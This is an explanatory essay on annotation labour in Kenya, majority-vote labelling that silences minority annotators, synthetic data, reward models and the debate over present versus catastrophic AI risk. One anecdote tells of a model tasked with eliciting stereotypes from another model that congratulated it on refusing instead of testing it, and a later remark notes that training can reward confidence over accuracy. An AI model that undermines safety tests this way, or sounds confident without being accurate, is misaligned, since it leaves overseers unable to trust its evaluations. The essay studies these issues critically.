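Outsourced data work brings wages to places where work is scarce. Sama, one of the main outsourcing companies in East Africa, was founded to offer people work instead of aid, according to Ankers Brailsford's student report, *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*. Fairwork, though critical, puts the pay slightly above the minimum wage. Even a bad contract may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise be unemployed, and moving the company to another country would not help that person.

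Losing the work is a real risk. Radio Generation's *Mutemi* mentions recent job cuts at Sama, which used to moderate content for Meta. An outsourcing company that depends on a few large clients has little power to raise wages, and a client can look for a cheaper supplier.

This is a good argument for keeping the jobs, but it only partly justifies their terms. It costs a company very little to give workers a copy of their contract or explain how it calculates their scores. Counselling and pay for time spent waiting for work cost more, and could influence where a client sends its work. Comparing the wage with unemployment also leaves out later harm to the worker. A moderator who develops a lasting mental illness and has no medical cover may end up worse off than one would expect from the wage alone.

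### Does expert annotation change the picture?

By 2026 a better-paid kind of data work had grown quickly. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write difficult questions, grade a model's answers and correct its reasoning. If companies pay well for this, the industry no longer seems to undervalue data work.

It does refute the broadest version of the claim. Developers have found that some data are worth a lot of money, which is close to what Sambasivan and colleagues were urging in 2021. But good pay for some annotators is little evidence of what the others earn. If 90 of 100 annotators earn $2 an hour and the other ten earn $50, the average is $6.80, although nine in ten earn less than a third of that. If a company then automates 40 of the low-paid jobs, the average rises to $10 without anyone getting a raise.

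The growth of expert annotation therefore seems to be dividing the workforce more than ending undervaluation. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee better pay. The doctors and nurses in the 2021 study were experts, yet developers often added data collection to their duties without adequate pay. Aman came from Tigray and was judging posts about the war there, yet his employer measured him by speed and accuracy scores. Companies seem to pay well when they recruit people for a recognised qualification, but much less when they draw on the expertise of workers already hired as routine labour.

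Some data workers do move into better work. A few data collectors in the 2021 study learned enough on the job to start businesses, for example in identifying seeds, and Kinyua and Asia mention better-paid annotation through the online platform Remotasks. Recognised certificates could help more people do the same. Global Compact Kenya says that digital training in Kenya generally suffers from weak recognition of certificates and poor links to jobs.

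### What Kenyan workers' associations ask for

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union want fair pay, transparent contracts, psychological support and safer workplaces. Kenyan data workers are not asking companies to abolish their jobs, according to AlgorithmWatch. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa writes in Tech Policy Press' *Technology Labor Rights and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* that the Communication Workers Union also has a branch for content moderators and other digital workers.

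Kinyua also supports campaigns that name and shame companies, and networks that connect workers in different countries. Such networks could make it harder for a client to escape complaints by moving the work to another country, provided that workers there join in.

Kenyan labour law gives data workers limited protection. Global Compact Kenya says that most digital workers count as independent contractors, which leaves them without a minimum wage, paid leave or social insurance. Employees of the outsourcing companies do have contracts, but they may struggle to get them. In the data-law study, one of the three Teleperformance workers in Kenya never received a contract, though the company sent the other two theirs. The researchers consider this a violation of the European law.

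## Whose judgement enters AI systems, and the link to AI safety

A moderator's hurried guess can become ground truth, and so can an honest judgement by someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a company in India asks ten annotators whether a post is abusive. The post contains a caste slur that sounds like teasing to people who have never been its target. Two annotators recognise the slur and answer yes. The other eight answer no, so the company follows the majority and adds the post to its training data as "acceptable".

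### How ten judgements become one label

The company had made this result likely before anyone voted. It recruited through a website that few Dalits used. Its instructions gave examples of religious and sexual abuse but none of caste abuse, so annotators who were unsure had no reason to check further. Its quality check compares each annotator with the majority. If 6 of every 100 posts contain slurs like this one, the two annotators who recognise them can match the majority at most 94% of the time. If the company drops anyone who scores below 95%, it will drop both, and none of the remaining annotators will flag these slurs in the next batch.

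Hiring more annotators from the same pool and taking a majority vote makes things worse. Suppose one in five annotators knows the slur and the rest never flag it. One annotator picked at random will catch it 20% of the time, a majority of three about 10% of the time, and a majority of ten less than 1%. Voting reduces mistakes that people make independently, but it reinforces a gap in knowledge that most of them share. As with the poaching records, testing on data from the same source won't reveal the gap.

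Real companies make similar choices. An industry practitioner interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) described a company that gave Kenyan moderators posts written in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Developers know about the problem with voting. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, acknowledges that majority vote may conflict with preserving minority opinions.

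In a 2025 moderation study by Abdelkadir, Kapania and others, seven people who knew the war in Tigray, including journalists and activists, spent four months labelling posts about it under rules based on those of X. They initially disagreed on 71% of posts, and still disagreed on 40% after discussion. Iyer (2025) reports in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* that 51% of the labels from majority voting differed from those the group reached through discussion.

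*Woyane* was one difficult word for moderators. Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* explains that it means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, while other Ethiopians and Eritreans may use it for a political party or for Tigrayans as a whole. A platform's rules may protect Tigrayans but not the party, so a moderator has to work out which one the writer meant.

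The 51% figure doesn't prove that the discussed labels were right. Sometimes one annotator persuaded the others, which could reflect better knowledge or just more confidence. But the fall from 71% to 40% suggests that many disagreements arose because some annotators knew things that others didn't. The remaining disagreements persisted even after the experts had listened to each other.

### What developers do about annotator diversity

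The main finding of *A hunt for the Snark* (Kapania, Taylor and Wang, 2023) is that AI practitioners often know that annotators' backgrounds matter but seldom design their datasets to account for them. The study draws on 16 interviews and a survey of 44 AI practitioners. Some obstacles were practical, such as knowing little about how annotators were recruited. Practitioners also tended to treat diversity as a form of bias, a source of variation to correct, so annotators who recognise a slur that others miss would count as a quality problem.

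In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) looked at how published research handles the same issue. They began with 30,897 records from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them by keyword, and kept 346 papers after reading. Three researchers then grouped the findings by theme. The team concluded that developers manufacture ground truth through a series of choices, and that the usual choices favour Western majorities.

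Many of these choices come before any vote. About 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, but most annotation tools are designed for desktop computers. Workers guess which answer the client wants when they fear losing pay. When a model suggests a label, people are more likely to confirm it than to disagree, which takes more work. In one study of tweets from Chicago, students missed aggression that community members flagged.

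The review also describes "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the mix of people whose judgement a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic, which would be a large number of decisions on a platform that handles millions of posts.

*The Consensus Trap* describes well what can go wrong, but is a poor guide to how often it does. Of the 346 papers reviewed, 256 came from three conferences on human-computer interaction and the social effects of technology. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, supplied more than half of the initial records but only 18 of the final papers, partly because the team filtered it more strictly. The review also reports that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data, but credits this to their motivation in one place and to their lived experience in another. The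 difference matters because a company could improve motivation without changing whom it hires.

### Would a representative group be enough?

One possible remedy is to recruit annotators in proportion to the population. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count*, tested this with judgements from 16,221 people in the United States on 102,463 online comments. They simulated teams of 20 moderators, changed who was on them, removed the comments the moderators wanted removed, and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group this eliminated.

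As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Proportional teams narrowed most of the gaps between groups but did not close them. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got as much protection as others only when about 40% of the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual. When five moderators voted on each comment, that threshold rose to roughly 70%, and Black users had less protection than white users until about 60% of the team was Black.

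The simulation covers only the United States, and the voting results rely on estimates of how people would have judged comments they never saw. But the reason for the pattern also applies elsewhere. A group that makes up a tenth of the population will usually lose a vote even when it has a tenth of the votes. In the slur example, a representative panel of ten might have only two Dalits. Recruiting Dalits helps them only if the company also changes how it uses their answers.

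### When one label is the right answer

Some disagreement is simply error, so a company that kept every dissenting answer would also keep its annotators' mistakes. Suppose the company in the example removes any post that at least two of ten annotators flag. This rule catches the slur, but if each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, it also removes about 9 in every 100 of them. Requiring a simple majority would remove almost none.

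Many tasks also have a right answer. Whether a scan shows a tumour, for example, doesn't depend on the annotator's background. Even where opinions differ, a platform must either leave a post up or take it down. Open disputes may also be fairly rare. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. But moderators may share a blind spot, so an undisputed case isn't necessarily correct.

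This objection is right about error, but in the slur example the majority was wrong. The word is a slur, and the two annotators who were outvoted were right. Even someone who believes there is only one right answer has reason to want them on the panel. Cases are harder when everyone understands the word and still disagrees. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, differ within communities, so a single label can't represent them all.

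Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a practical way to sort these cases. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on annotation projects, they separated five causes of bad labels:

- The annotator made an error, which training or feedback may fix.
- The instructions were ambiguous and need rewriting.
- The data don't contain enough information for anyone to answer.
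- The answer depends on personal values or beliefs.
- The wrong kind of annotator answered, for example a model in a study of human preferences.

Treating all five as error can be unfair as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators and refusing to pay them, although problems with the instructions or the data had probably caused it.

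A simple check is to ask the same person the same question some weeks later. They probably mean their answer if they repeat it, but may have been careless if it changes. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported doing this check, according to Harvey and colleagues.

Statistical methods can help too. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove random mistakes while keeping consistent differences between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the correct labels better than standard ways of combining answers. But to protect the two annotators in the example, it would need data on their caste, which Indian datasets often don't record and many people would have good reason not to disclose to an employer.

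### Replacing people with models

A company could avoid managing annotators by using a model to label data instead. This idea spread quickly after chatbots appeared, with papers such as *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). Some researchers and startups now also propose replacing interview subjects with models.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 researchers in the United States to try this. All had experience interviewing people, and 16 worked in universities. Each chose a recent project, wrote a description of a participant, and spent 30 to 45 minutes asking GPT-4 their interview questions. They then compared its answers with a transcript of a real interview.

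At first the model's answers impressed many of the researchers. The answers covered many of the themes that the real participants had raised, such as how little control older people have over their routines in care homes. Problems emerged as the conversations went on. A researcher called Cameron in the paper asked the model to play an 18-year-old, low-income Latina student who had just got into an elite university, and then a student with no stated background. The model described the second student as having prepared early and having strong family support, but it described the first student's community mainly in terms of what it lacked.

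The researchers raised six objections:

- The answers contained plenty of detail but few concrete events. Real people wandered off the subject, and one artist volunteered that his creative process involved drugs.
- Nobody could tell whose viewpoint an answer represented. One set of answers about workplace software mixed workers' complaints with benefits that managers talk about.
- Researchers could keep rewriting the description until they got the answers they expected.
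- The model rarely challenged a question, and the people whose online writing it had learned from never agreed to take part.
- It could replace the views of small communities with stereotypes.
- Its use could suggest that interviewing is just a slow way of collecting text.

Most of the researchers opposed using models as the main source of data. Some accepted them for training students, trying out questions, or simulating members of hate groups who would be unsafe to meet, but the researchers disagreed about each of these uses.

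The study gives good reasons for caution, but it wasn't a neutral test. The researchers knew which answers came from a model, and their profession has an interest in the result. The team also used only one model, now old, and gave it only short descriptions. Better models might produce livelier anecdotes, but they wouldn't solve the problem of consent, and more convincing invented anecdotes could be more misleading.

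The best reply comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), which starts with real people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% right.

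This is strong evidence that a model can predict many survey answers from a long interview, and it weakens the claim that simulated people can only be caricatures. It gives less support to the proposal to do without participants, because every simulation began with a two-hour interview with a real person. Predicting answers to known questions also does not show that a model would raise topics a researcher had not thought to ask about.

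### Synthetic data in AI development

AI developers use simulated people for more than research interviews. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners building generative AI and ten experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners described their projects, and the experts discussed three scenarios based on the practitioners' accounts.

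Practitioners used one model to write training data for another, simulate its users, and grade its answers, mainly because this was faster and cheaper. A human security expert might take 45 minutes to write one example of a harmful exchange, while some teams needed thousands of test prompts within weeks.

Practitioners had less control over the results than they had hoped. One wanted prompts reflecting a range of cultural stereotypes and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example about Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. Most checked their data by scrolling through a sample. One team relied on the model's confidence in its output, and the practitioner who described this admitted it was circular.

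Several interviewees objected that models learn about minority groups largely from what others write about them. One practitioner said that the resulting data felt almost like "a caricature of that group". The experts also worried that synthetic data cuts the link between people and the datasets that describe them, leaving them less able to object. Another concern was using similar models at several stages. If the model that writes the tests can't recognise a caste slur, none of the tests will contain it, and a filter that also misses the slur will pass.

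Kapania and colleagues argue that many evaluations might not happen without synthetic data, and that models could spare human annotators some of the most disturbing material. They don't conclude that developers should stop using synthetic data, but want them to document how they made it, check it more systematically and consult the people it describes. All four authors worked for a large technology company during the research, which gave them access to industry discussions but, as they acknowledge, may also have affected how they framed the risks.

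### Human ratings as a choice of values

The same questions arise in alignment, which means making AI systems act on the intentions and values they are meant to follow. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. They then train the main model to produce answers with high scores.

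Many reward models are based on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. Suppose, in another invented example, that a user asks whether to marry someone of another caste against their parents' wishes. Answer A stresses family harmony, and answer B stresses the user's own choice. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula puts its score 0.85 above B's, and training pushes the model towards A for every user. If the company recruits in another city, where 70 of 100 raters prefer B, training pushes the model towards B. The company's choice of city therefore determines which values the model favours, even though no rater has made a mistake.

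Such disagreement is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone. Yet major public preference datasets record either one person's choice or a single combined label.

Developers' values matter as well as raters', because developers write the instructions. Those instructions matter even more when a model does the rating. Models can also hinder safety testing. One practitioner in the synthetic data study used a model to try to elicit stereotypes from another model. When the second model refused, the first replied with congratulations, and the test produced nothing useful.

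Human oversight also depends on raters. If raters defer to a confident answer, as people do when they treat AI as an authority, training can reward confidence instead of accuracy.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

Part of AI safety concerns catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. None of the publications that dblp listed for Kapania up to November 2025 has a title about catastrophic risk. Kapania's work instead connects to AI safety by studying the human judgements that alignment methods also rely on.

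Researchers disagree about whether focusing on possible AI catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that it does in a 2023 statement, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored current harms such as the exploitation of workers. Gebru was also an author of the Tigray study, but her criticism of the letter should not be attributed to Kapania.

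On the other side, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its supporters can point to survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. The experiments are good evidence about public concern, but they don't settle whether attention to catastrophic risks draws money, researchers and lawmakers' time away from present harms, which would do more damage than a shift in public concern.

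Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argued that the near-term and long-term camps have enough in common to work together. Human ratings are a good example. A rating process that discards the two people who recognise a slur could also discard the two who notice dangerous chemical advice in an answer, so both camps have reason to fix it. They may still disagree about which problem a company should pay to test for first.
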